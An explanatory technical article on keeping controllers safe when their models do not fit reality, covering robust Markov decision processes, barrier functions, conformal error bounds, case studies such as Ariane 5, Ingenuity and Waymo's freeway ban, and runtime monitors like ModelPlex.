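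If independence holds and the sets are convex (they contain every mixture of their members), the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Dropping independence makes the problem NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, shows that even finding the worst case for a single fixed controller is then NP-hard. Intermediate conditions let the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), these conditions give less pessimistic results than full independence but make the problem harder.

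Nilim and El Ghaoui also distinguish between probabilities that are unknown but fixed and probabilities that can vary from step to step within the set. They solve the varying case, because the fixed one seems to be hard, and use the result as a cautious bound for both. The guarantee therefore still holds when the environment changes, such as when the road becomes slippery halfway through a trip, as long as the new probabilities are also in the set.

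The bound can be very cautious if the environment is fixed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with two actions. One always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but nobody knows which is which. In the worst case, a controller without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, which reaches the good state half the time. A controller with memory can identify the good action after one attempt.

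### Barrier functions under disturbance

The usual condition on a barrier function h is h′ ≥ −γ·h. If a disturbance can reduce h′ by up to D, only the weaker condition h′ ≥ −γ·h − D is guaranteed. The system can then cross the original limit, but h never falls below −D/γ. For the tank under its original rule, with γ = 1/T, this gives an upper limit of m + D·T, the same as the calculation with the unmodelled pipe.

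Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, call this property input-to-state safety. A system has it if it always stays in a set slightly larger than the original safe set, by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance and goes to zero with it. To protect the original limit, engineers can start from a smaller set. A tank designed for a limit of m − D·T follows the rule f ≤ (m − D·T − x)/T, the same as the repaired rule above.

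Some controllers are safe in the model but lack this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example x′ = −x + x²·u, where x has to stay at or below 2. With no control action, x shrinks towards zero, so the system is safe. But if a disturbance of 1 is added to u when x is 2, then x′ is −2 + 4 = 2. The disturbance has more effect as x grows, and in the model x reaches infinity in about 0.7 seconds. The controller u = −x² pushes back harder as x gets larger. With a disturbance of size D, it provably keeps x at or below 2 + D²/4. This bound is conservative, because at x = 2 the new controller ensures that x′ is at most −18 + 4D, so x cannot pass 2 unless D is greater than 4.5.

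The extra push can be a drawback in normal operation. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a heavy truck behind a vehicle that braked from 15 metres per second to a stop. They designed the controller with a simple model that left out air drag, rolling resistance and delays in the engine and brakes, then tested it on a detailed simulation that included them. The truck did not crash, but it came closer to the vehicle ahead than the specified safe distance.

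They then added a term that pushes the truck away from the limit with a strength of 1/ε₀, where ε₀ is a number the designer chooses. In theory, the truck can now fall short of the safe distance by at most ε₀D²/4, so halving the disturbance D cuts the maximum shortfall to a quarter. With ε₀ = 2.5, the truck still came too close. With ε₀ = 1.5, it kept its distance but left a larger gap when driving at constant speed, which Alan and colleagues expect would lead other vehicles to cut in. They therefore let ε₀ grow with the distance from the limit, so the push is strong near the limit and weak elsewhere. The truck then stayed safe without leaving a large gap in steady traffic.

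These formulas assume that the actuators can deliver whatever push the controller commands. For a real truck, as for the tank's drain, some disturbances are too large for any choice of ε₀ to handle.

### A game against the disturbance

Reachability analysis can also allow for disturbances, by treating safety as a game. The controller acts to keep the system out of the unsafe states, while an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance, within its bounds, to push the system in. The safe set contains every state from which the controller can win. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) point out in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that the controller can take any action inside this set, as long as it takes the computed safe action at the boundary.

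For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the solution is simple. Suppose the brakes should slow the car by 6 m/s² but may fall short by up to D. The opponent does best by always weakening the brakes as much as possible, and the car does best by braking fully. The safe set is therefore d > v²/(2(6 − D)). At 20 metres per second, the required distance is:

| Possible shortfall D (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) |
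|---|---|
| 0 | 33 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 |
| 6 | No distance is enough |

Allowing for the first unit of uncertainty takes 7 metres, and allowing for the fifth takes 100. A single figure for the distance that robustness requires is therefore of little use without the value of D.

In more complex systems, a computer has to solve a differential equation for the value of the game at every point of a grid, which is practical only for a few variables. The rules also favour the opponent. In the version that *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) sets out, the opponent commits to a strategy before the controller chooses its actions, but that strategy can respond to each action at the moment the controller takes it. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that this advantage makes the resulting notion of safety conservative.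 Wind and wet roads do not react to the controller's actions, so the real system is often safe in states that the analysis rules out.

### Error bounds from data

All these methods need a value for D. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that calculates this value from past errors, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution or the quality of the model.

Suppose engineers record 99 runs of the tank, note the largest unmodelled flow in each, and sort these values from smallest to largest. If the next run is of the same kind as the others, its largest unmodelled flow is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than the 95th recorded value with probability at least 95 percent. If that value is 0.08 litres per second, the engineers can set D = 0.08, and the repaired rule prevents an overflow in the next run with at least that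 probability. In general, for n recorded runs and a permitted risk α, D is the k-th smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

Because the engineers ranked the largest error from each run, the 95 percent applies to whole runs. If they had ranked errors from single control periods, it would apply to one control period, and a controller that makes two decisions a second and only just met that figure would exceed the bound about 360 times an hour. High confidence also requires many runs. For 99.9 percent, k is larger than n unless there are at least 999 runs.

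The argument about rankings requires the recorded runs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on the order in which they occur. If 99 runs took place in dry weather and the next takes place in a storm, the storm run is much more likely to rank last. Li and colleagues note that the confidence conformal monitoring provides can no longer be trusted after such a shift. Using the result in the controller can also break exchangeability. If the engineers recorded the runs with D = 0 and then switch to a rule with D = 0.08, the tank operates at different levels, and any unmodelled flow that depends on the level changes too.

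Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extend the method to systems that behave differently after deployment. They assume a known limit on the statistical distance between the old and new distributions and choose a more cautious bound based on it. For example, if the total variation distance is at most 0.03, no event's probability changes by more than 0.03. The engineers can therefore use the 98th of the 99 values, which covers 98 percent of runs under the old conditions and at least 95 percent under the new ones. If the distance may be 0.05, no amount of data from the old conditions can guarantee 95 percent coverage, because the 5 percent of runs that have changed could contain errors of any size.

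The extension replaces the assumption that nothing has changed with one about how much has changed, so a small shift no longer voids the guarantee. But data from before the shift cannot establish how large it is.

### Where does the set come from?

A set estimated from data mainly accounts for the limited number of observations. Two failures in 200 trials suggest a failure probability of 0.01, with an upper limit of about 0.03 at 95 percent confidence. A range like the one in the ten-step example might come from such an estimate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that a guarantee calculated for such a set holds at least as often as the set contains the true model. With 20 failures in 2,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure probability falls to about 0.0145, and the guaranteed limit on the ten-step risk falls from 26 to 14 percent.

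More data therefore gives a stronger guarantee for the old environment, but a smaller change can invalidate it. If rain raises the failure probability to 0.025, the new value is still within the range from 200 trials but outside the range from 2,000. To allow for rain, engineers have to test in rain or widen the range beyond what sampling error requires.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) shows how a seemingly generous range can fail to contain the true probabilities. In its example, a robot moves left or right along a line, and each move succeeds with probability 0.75. The modeller allows for anything from 0.65 to 0.85. A wind to the right then raises the probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. Both are outside the range, although the success rate averaged over equal numbers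 of moves in each direction is still 0.75.

Making the set very large avoids such misses, but Fisac and colleagues note that cautious bounds shrink the safe set and restrict what the controller can do, while narrow ones may not contain the real system's behaviour. In the extreme case, the system does not move at all. Suppose a delivery robot needs four seconds to cross a station hall, and people may walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second. By the time the robot has crossed, each person could be anywhere within six metres of their starting point, so in a busy hall every route is potentially blocked and the robot stays where it is. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that better predictions of each person's path would not solve it in a dense crowd, because people get through crowds by making room for one another. They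 proposed that robots should take this cooperation into account when planning.

That proposal makes the set smaller by assuming that people will make room. The assumption is probably sensible in a station hall, but the guarantee now depends on it. Standing still is usually a safe alternative for a small robot indoors, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

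### Restricting the operating domain

Engineers can also keep the set small by restricting where and when the system runs. At 20 metres per second, a car designed for all weather needs the 50-metre gap for wet roads, but a car that drives only on dry roads needs 33 metres. The restriction moves part of the problem from the controller to whoever decides whether the road is dry, since the environment is no more predictable than before.

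People or machines must therefore be able to check the boundary of the domain. Seshia and colleagues would like designers to find the weakest assumption that still guarantees the specification, but they accept that designers may need a stronger one that the system can monitor efficiently. The braking proof assumes a road on which the car can decelerate at 6 m/s², which the car cannot measure without braking hard. "No rain today and a temperature above 5 degrees" is easy to check, but it excludes many roads with good grip. It also admits a road with spilled oil, so it is not strictly a safe substitute.

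Conditions can also change while the system is running, so a domain needs a margin at its edge, like the one at the top of the tank. With 33 metres of clear road visible, a car's highest safe speed is 20 metres per second in the dry and about 16 in the wet. Slowing from the first speed to the second at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes nearly two seconds. To stay within its guarantee throughout, the car must detect the rain at least that long before the road becomes slippery, or drive more slowly whenever rain is possible.

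Several parties share in enforcing the operating domain. The manufacturer defines it and can build in some limits, such as a mapped area that the car will not leave. A pilot or other operator has to apply the limits that the machine cannot check, and US law requires pilots to follow the operating limits in an aircraft's approved flight manual. California has required makers of driverless cars to disclose the operating domain and certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside it. A regulator can also narrow the domain later, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

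## What has happened when systems met conditions outside their models?

Waymo's cars lost access to California's freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure. Waymo had used accident statistics to argue that the cars were safe. The Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars helicopter Ingenuity both crashed in conditions their designs did not cover. Their engineers had relied on calculations and tests. Formally verified controllers have also failed in conditions outside their models, though in simulators and worked examples, not on real roads.

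### A brake command that speeds the car up

The organisers of a 2025 research challenge supplied a written specification of a self-driving highway car, a simulator called highway-env and neural networks trained in it. Prebet and colleagues used the specification to prove that a car following their rule never collides with another car in the same lane, however long the trip. The proof allows reaction times and braking strength to vary. It assumes that the car can always brake with at least a stated force, that the car ahead never brakes harder than a stated maximum, and that the command "brake" slows the car down.

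In the simulator, "brake" could make the car accelerate. Each command from the supplied networks raised or lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simpler controller then brought the car to that speed. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15 and the car sped up. "Faster" could likewise slow the car down, as Prebet and colleagues note in their slides. The proof did not apply to these networks because they did not control acceleration directly. The researchers changed the simulator's settings so that each command set the acceleration, and trained a new network.

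The new network never crashed in 1,000 simulated drives in the simulator's usual traffic. The verification program NCubeV then searched for regions of states in which the network breaks the proved rule, and the researchers ran simulations from the regions it found. They later trained and checked a second network in the same way:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 16 units |
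| Crashes in 1,000 drives behind a hard-braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions where the network breaks the rule | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from those regions, usual traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from those regions, hard-braking car ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network had little chance to learn about emergency stops because highway-env moves the other cars with a formula designed for studying traffic jams, and cars following that formula rarely brake hard. Highway-env also gives the controlled car full braking power at all times, although the specification guarantees less. For the second network, the researchers gave cars a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. They also started most training drives in states from which the car could still avoid a collision.

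Neither network passed its check, although each had a perfect record in the kind of traffic it had trained in. The crash counts don't show which network is safer, because the second check covered up to five cars and the first only two, and all these simulations started from states in which the network was known to make mistakes.

In 221 of the second network's crashes, the car would have hit the one ahead even if it had braked, which the proof rules out. The simulator's arithmetic caused these crashes. A car braking from 10 metres per second at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, but it travels 10.5 metres in a simulator that updates it ten times a second and moves it at its old speed during each step. With finer steps these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network itself remained.

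Prebet and colleagues also tested a shield, a program that lets the network choose only among actions the proved rule permits. Such a shield normally checks whether the cars move as the model predicts. If they don't, the proof no longer applies and the shield stops intervening. In highway-env this would have happened in most states, leaving the network unprotected, so they relaxed the check to test only whether the current positions and speeds were within the proof's invariant. They had to loosen even this check because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the limit.

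With the shield, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 drives in usual traffic or in 1,000 behind a hard-braking car. In usual traffic, it also scored as well as without the shield. This is strong evidence that the shield works in this simulator, but it is partly experimental, because the relaxed check no longer establishes that the cars move as the proof assumes.

The researchers treat the simulator as faulty because it contradicts the written specification. They concede that a model can also be wrong, and that there isn't always a specification to show which one is.

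### How often the assumptions held for a ground robot

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) expected their model to be inexact and built in a tolerance. Their robot follows a series of waypoints, each with a speed limit. They formally proved that it obeys the limit whenever it is within a distance ε of a waypoint, and that it can always reach the next one. Further proofs extend the safety result to the machine code of the program that supervises the robot.

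The model assumes that the robot moves along straight lines and circular arcs, give or take the tolerance ε, which was one metre in the tests. It also assumes perfect sensing and sensible waypoints. The researchers tested the safety layer on a car in AirSim, a simulator with more detailed physics. During each drive, one monitor checked the controller's choices and another checked whether the car's motion fitted the model. The controller's choices failed in fewer than 5 percent of checks on every course, but the motion failed much more often:

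| Course | Gentlest automatic controller | Fastest automatic controller | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 8% at 6.3 m/s | 14% at 12.6 m/s | 41% at 9.9 m/s |
| Tight turns | 4% at 4.0 m/s | 11% at 4.7 m/s | 21% at 9.7 m/s |
| Wide curves | 66% at 29.5 m/s | 66% at 29.5 m/s | 48% at 28.9 m/s |

Controllers generally departed from the model more often at higher speeds, a trade-off Bohrer and colleagues emphasise. Rough steering also caused departures at low speed. A controller that could only switch between hard left and hard right failed the motion check 37 percent of the time on the rectangle at 4.3 metres per second, and it couldn't complete the wide curves.

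Whenever the motion failed the check, the safety layer braked until it could return control. The car never violated its safety requirement. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the assumptions hold in practice, which seems fair for a gentle controller on the two slower courses. On the wide curves, however, the guarantee did not apply for about two thirds of the time. Braking has no equally strong guarantee once the model has failed, so the evidence that the car was safe during those periods comes only from a few simulated drives. A larger ε would have made the assumption true more often, but also let the car stray further from its path.

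### An obstacle that moves out of the way

A valid proof can also cover a controller that is clearly dangerous. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, demonstrate this with a car that has to stop for stationary obstacles. Their model repeats four steps:

1. The environment places an obstacle at any distance that leaves the car room to stop, which means at least v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b its braking deceleration.
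2. The driving software requests an acceleration of at most A.
3. The safety controller works out whether accelerating at A for a full control period would take the car past the obstacle. If so, it brakes. Otherwise it allows the request.
4. The car moves for up to T seconds.

The assumption in step 1 looks harmless, because no controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car, so the modeller has to exclude such cases. The fault is in step 3, where the controller accounts for how far the car will travel but not how fast it will then be going.

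Suppose T is 1 second, A is 2 m/s² and b is 3 m/s², and the car is stationary one metre from the obstacle. At full acceleration it would travel exactly one metre, so the controller allows a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car has covered 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 1.8²/6 = 0.54 metres to stop, but has only 0.1 metres.

A real car would now hit the obstacle. In the model, step 1 repeats, and the environment must again leave the car room to stop. The obstacle must therefore move from 1 metre to at least 1.44 metres from the car's starting point. The model discards every run in which the obstacle stays at 1 metre, and in the remaining runs the car never passes the obstacle. The theorem prover accepts the proof, which is logically valid.

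Selvaraj and colleagues constructed this hypothetical example to expose the error. In their repaired version, the controller also checks that the car could still stop after accelerating. Accelerating and then stopping would take 1 + 2²/6 ≈ 1.67 metres, so the controller refuses the request. They also prove that this kind of mistake cannot occur if, in every state the invariant allows, the environment can leave the obstacle where it is. The faulty proof used the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle", which violates this condition. With the stronger invariant "the car has room to stop", the proof fails for the faulty controller and succeeds for the repaired one.

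A second faulty model assumes that the driving software is so cautious that the safety controller never has to act. An engineer can detect this by deleting the safety controller from the model and checking whether the proof still holds. If it does, the proof is no evidence that the safety controller works.

Checking the assumptions while the car was driving would not have helped with the moving obstacle, because the first violation occurred when the car was already 0.1 metres from it and unable to stop.

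### Ariane 5's first flight

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Its engineers had not formally verified the software that failed, but they had argued that certain numbers would stay within range. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened.

The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its orientation and movement, came from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. Its software converted some large-format numbers into 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers identified seven variables that might be too large to convert, but protected only four of them to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of these three was the horizontal bias, a quantity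 related to the rocket's horizontal speed.

That reasoning assumed a flight like Ariane 4's. Ariane 5 travels horizontally considerably faster early in its flight, so the horizontal bias went out of range about 37 seconds after ignition began. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. A backup unit running in parallel used the same software and the same measurements, so it shut down at almost the same moment. Without guidance data, the rocket veered off course and broke up.

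The calculation that failed wasn't needed in flight. It aligned the system on the launch pad, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while so that a brief interruption of the countdown would not require another 45 minutes of alignment. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its engineers kept the feature so that both rockets would have the same software.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board criticised the idea that earlier use on Ariane 4 had shown the inertial reference units to be suitable for Ariane 5. Ariane 5's trajectory data already existed and contradicted this idea, but the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units on it. Engineers did simulate complete flights, but with software in place of the real units. The Board concluded that a ground test of the units with simulated acceleration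 signals would have exposed the fault.

A formal proof based on Ariane 4's speeds would have been valid but would not have saved Ariane 5. It might have helped indirectly, because the verifiers would have had to state the limit on the horizontal bias as an assumption. The source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The Board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating restrictions, which would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

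### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA built the Mars helicopter Ingenuity for up to five test flights within 30 days, but it made 72 in almost three years. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), its navigation system estimated speed by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Engineers designed the system for flat, pebbly terrain, where it was more than adequate for the five planned flights. The case for relying on it was an engineering argument about that kind of terrain, and the account mentions no formal proof.

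By 18 January 2024, the helicopter had reached an area of steep sand ripples with few visible features. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began to descend after 19 seconds, and about a second later the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. All four rotor blades snapped. In the most likely scenario, the helicopter landed on a slope while moving sideways too fast, and the sudden tilt overloaded the spinning blades, but the investigators say the data also fit other scenarios. According to SpaceNews, the pilot Håvard Grip named bland terrain as the root cause, possibly in combination with the slopes.

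Ingenuity's crash doesn't refute the original argument, which covered five flights over suitable ground. The helicopter would have achieved much less if it had kept to those conditions. The extra risk was easy to justify because the aircraft was experimental, carried no passengers and had already completed its task. But the long record of earlier flights was weaker evidence than it seemed, because success over pebbles does not show that the camera can track bare sand.

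### Waymo's cars in a construction closure

The public case for the safety of Waymo's cars is statistical. The company compares its cars' rate of injury crashes per mile with that of human drivers. Applying this comparison to future trips requires assuming that they will involve a similar mix of situations and that injury crashes are a good measure of the danger.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car appeared to try to get round a highway patrol operation that was holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that Waymo cars had driven into construction zones in May. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to correct the problem, and the state had imposed earlier restrictions.

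California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring the cars from freeways. The order covers commercial service and driverless testing, and applies until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The company then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

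Waymo says that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't add to its count of injury crashes. Even a serious weakness in construction zones might barely affect the comparison with human drivers. Suppose driverless cars normally cause injuries at a fifth of the average human rate, but at ten times the average human rate in construction zones, which account for one in every 10,000 miles they drive. Their overall injury rate would rise only from 20.0 to 20.1 percent of the human average. A system can therefore have a low average injury rate and still respond dangerously to a rare condition, and in this case workers in the closed lane would bear most of the danger.

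The regulator acted on the recurring incursions without waiting for enough injuries to change the average. It also chose a boundary that the cars can recognise, since their maps show which roads are freeways. A rule against entering active closures would have relied on the ability that had failed. The drawback is that Waymo also loses many miles of freeway with no construction. The restriction reduces exposure to the problem but doesn't remove it, because the cars continued to drive on city streets, where road works also occur.

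### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, someone could have found the mismatch beforehand from information that already existed:

| Case | Support for safety | Setting | Earlier evidence of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway networks | Formal proof of a rule, which the networks broke | Simulator | The simulator's settings |
| Ground robot | Formal proof with a tolerance | Simulator | The designers expected some mismatch |
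| Moving obstacle | Formal proof | Worked example | The model itself |
| Ariane 5 | Engineering argument | Real flight | The planned trajectory |
| Ingenuity | Engineering argument | Real flight | The stated design terrain |
| Waymo | Accident statistics | Public roads | The incidents in May |

Several of the errors arose where one group's work met another's. "Brake" meant different things in the specification and the simulator. The people who planned Ariane 5's trajectory knew how fast the rocket would travel, but the specification used by the supplier of the inertial units left this out. In such cases, each part can pass its own checks while the combination fails. Testing the complete system under the intended conditions could have revealed the conflict, but verifying each part more thoroughly would not have.

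Conditions outside a system's model did not always lead to an accident. On some drives, the ground robot was outside its model for much of the drive without breaking a safety rule, and Ingenuity far outlasted its planned mission. The outcome depended partly on how the system responded. The robot braked, whereas Ariane 5's inertial units shut down while the rocket still needed them.

These six cases cannot show how often such failures happen, because we included them only where something went wrong or researchers were looking for a mismatch. A selection of successes could include the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, where verification revealed questionable advisories for engineers to examine. Public records also overrepresent dramatic failures, since an inquiry board is more likely to investigate a rocket explosion than a warehouse robot that stops for no good reason.

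The two crashes involved systems without a formal proof, but this does not show that proof prevents physical losses, because none of the three formally verified controllers operated in the physical world in these studies. All three studies also used the same logic and theorem prover, so they are a narrow sample even of formal verification.

One example is enough to show that something can happen, such as a dangerous controller having a valid proof. Estimating how often it happens requires counting every occasion when it could have happened. Bohrer and colleagues have such a count for simulated driving, and Waymo has one for public roads, but the other cases provide none for deployed systems.

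## Can a controller detect that its model no longer fits?

A runtime monitor can compare what happens during operation with what the model allows. The simplest check for the water tank is whether the level is still between 0 and m, but if the level is above m, the tank has already overflowed. A useful monitor has to detect a departure from the model's predicted water behaviour before the tank is full.

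Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex to detect when a controller's model no longer fits. It turns a proved model into a formula about two consecutive measurements. If the formula has been true in every cycle so far, the proof covers the current run.

### Deriving the check for the tank

The tank's proof is about every possible run of the model. ModelPlex asks instead whether at least one run leads from the previous measurement to the current one. Let x be the previous level, x⁺ the current one, f⁺ the flow in between and t⁺ the time that has passed. In differential dynamic logic, angle brackets mean "after some run", so the question is whether this formula is true:

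⟨ ( f := ∗ ; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T) ; t := 0 ; { x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )∗ ⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

A small on-board computer cannot search through all runs of a model in every cycle, so a theorem prover simplifies the formula in advance:

1. It removes the outer star. One cycle is enough, because the monitor repeats the check after every cycle.
2. It replaces the free choice of f with a condition on the observed flow, −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T.
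3. It solves the equation x′ = f. A constant flow f⁺ changes the level from x to x + f⁺·t⁺ in t⁺ seconds, so the new reading has to equal that value.
4. It collects the model's remaining conditions. Neither level may be negative, and t⁺ must be between 0 and T.

The result is the check:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T

The prover cannot settle these conditions beforehand because they depend on the measurements. During operation, the monitor substitutes the measured values and evaluates the conditions with simple arithmetic. Deriving the check by hand is error-prone. For example, one might read t := 0 in the model as requiring t⁺ = 0, although t only starts at zero and then increases.

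Suppose m = 10 litres, T = 0.5 seconds, the level is 9 litres and the controller chooses a flow of 0.6 litres per second. Half a second later the level should be 9.3 litres. If the gauge reads 9.35, the check fails, and an unmodelled pipe delivering 0.1 litres per second would explain the difference. The check also fails if the computer takes 0.7 seconds to make its next decision, even if the level has risen at the expected rate.

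A short induction shows that a passed check extends the proof to the real tank. The first measured level is between 0 and m, as the proof requires. Each passed check shows that the model has a run from one measurement to the next. Joined together, these runs form one long run of the model, and the proof shows that every such run stays between 0 and m.

For the tank, this conclusion about the present level adds little, because the gauge already shows the level. The failed check is more useful because it reveals the extra pipe while the tank still has 0.65 litres of room.

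### Before and after each command

The formula above is ModelPlex's model monitor. It runs at the start of each cycle and checks the cycle that just ended. By then the previous command has already taken effect, so ModelPlex has two more monitors that check each command before it reaches the valves.

The controller monitor checks only whether each command from the controller obeys the proved rule, −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T. If it doesn't, a command already proved safe replaces it, so the controller itself does not need to be verified.

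The prediction monitor checks whether the command would keep the tank safe until the next decision even if the real flow differed from the model by up to D. For an unmodelled inflow, the condition is x + (f + D)·T ≤ m, which is the tank's robust rule in another form. If a command passes this check and the model monitor's check then fails, the tank is still within its limits as long as the deviation was at most D.

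Mitsch and Platzer's simulation of the one-litre tank shows why one monitor is not enough. They programmed the controller to choose a flow that became unsafe in its third cycle, and the controller monitor rejected that command immediately. The controller monitor could not detect the unmodelled inflow that began later, at 12 seconds, because the command was fine. The model monitor detected the inflow at 14 seconds, when the cycle ended.

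These monitors need very little computing power. The theorem prover KeYmaera X automatically derived controller monitors for the tank, a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a ground robot in 0.3 to 23 seconds each. The finished formulas contain 12 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations.

The condition x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ is too strict in practice because no gauge is exact. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add known limits on sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance to the model, prove that the expanded model is safe, and derive the monitor from it. If the gauge may be wrong by up to u litres, for instance, the controller has to leave u litres of extra room. With a reading of 9.9 litres and u = 0.02, the permitted flow falls from 0.2 to 0.16 litres per second.

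A tolerance also makes small deviations harder to detect. If each reading may be off by up to 0.02 litres, the difference between two readings may be off by up to 0.04, so the monitor has to accept discrepancies of that size. A leak of 0.05 litres per second removes 0.025 litres in half a second, so the monitor can easily miss it. After a minute the leak has removed 3 litres, more than gauge error can explain. To find such a leak, a monitor has to combine evidence from many cycles.

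### Scoring a model's predictions

Monitors for probabilistic models have to combine evidence, because a single unlikely event does not show that a model is wrong. Henzinger and colleagues call their method alignment monitoring, where alignment means how well the model fits the system. Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. The monitor then observes the actual next state and scores the prediction.

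The Brier score, a common choice, adds the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, counting the actual outcome as 1 and every other outcome as 0. Suppose the model says that a normal tank becomes high with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays normal. If it stays normal, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it becomes high, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. Lower scores are better, and the true probabilities give the lowest expected score.

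The monitor averages the scores and calculates an interval around the average to estimate the true value. The true value is the average score one would expect so far, given the system's real probabilities. Henzinger and colleagues use a confidence sequence, an interval wide enough that the probability of it ever missing the true value, at any step of an unlimited run, is at most a chosen δ. An ordinary 95 percent interval is narrower, but it has a 5 percent chance of missing the true value each time the monitor calculates it, so a monitor that recalculated it after every step would eventually be wrong.

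The method requires a score with known limits and a monitor that can observe the system's state, but the environment can change.

An average score is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the model predicts that the tank becomes high with probability 0.2. If that is correct, its expected score is 0.32. If the real probability falls to 0.1, the model is wrong, but its expected score improves to 0.20 because the tank has become easier to predict. A model that used the correct probability of 0.1 would score 0.18. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also provide a monitor that tracks the difference between two models' scores.

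The monitor was tested on eight standard probabilistic models. Each had one version with random noise in the probabilities and another with the probabilities inverted, so that likely steps became unlikely. The monitor compared each version with four reference models, including the correct one. It decided which model was better within 1,000 observations in 60 of the 64 comparisons, and the average number of observations it needed ranged from 29 to 562. In three of the four undecided comparisons, it could not distinguish the noisy version from the correct model.

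The basic monitor stores only three running totals, so its memory use does not grow with time. On a laptop processor, one step took about 260 microseconds with a million possible outcomes, which is fast enough for a controller that makes ten decisions a second.

### Betting against a robust model

If a proof covers a range of probabilities, the monitor should raise an alarm only when the real ones are outside that range. Kurečka and colleagues built a monitor for this in October 2026. It starts with an imaginary balance of 1 and, at every step, bets on what will happen next. It may use only bets that make no profit on average under any probabilities in the range.

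If the real probabilities are in the range, the total has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would have more than 1 on average, which these bets rule out. An alarm set to go off at 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of going off falsely during the run, however long the run lasts.

Their windy robot's moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95, but the model allows at most 0.85. A bet could multiply the total by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. This bet is allowed because its average factor under the model is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1. In the wind, the logarithm of the total grows on average by 0.95·ln 1.1 + 0.05·ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045 per step. If the robot keeps moving right, the total reaches 20 after about ln 20/0.045 ≈ 67 steps.

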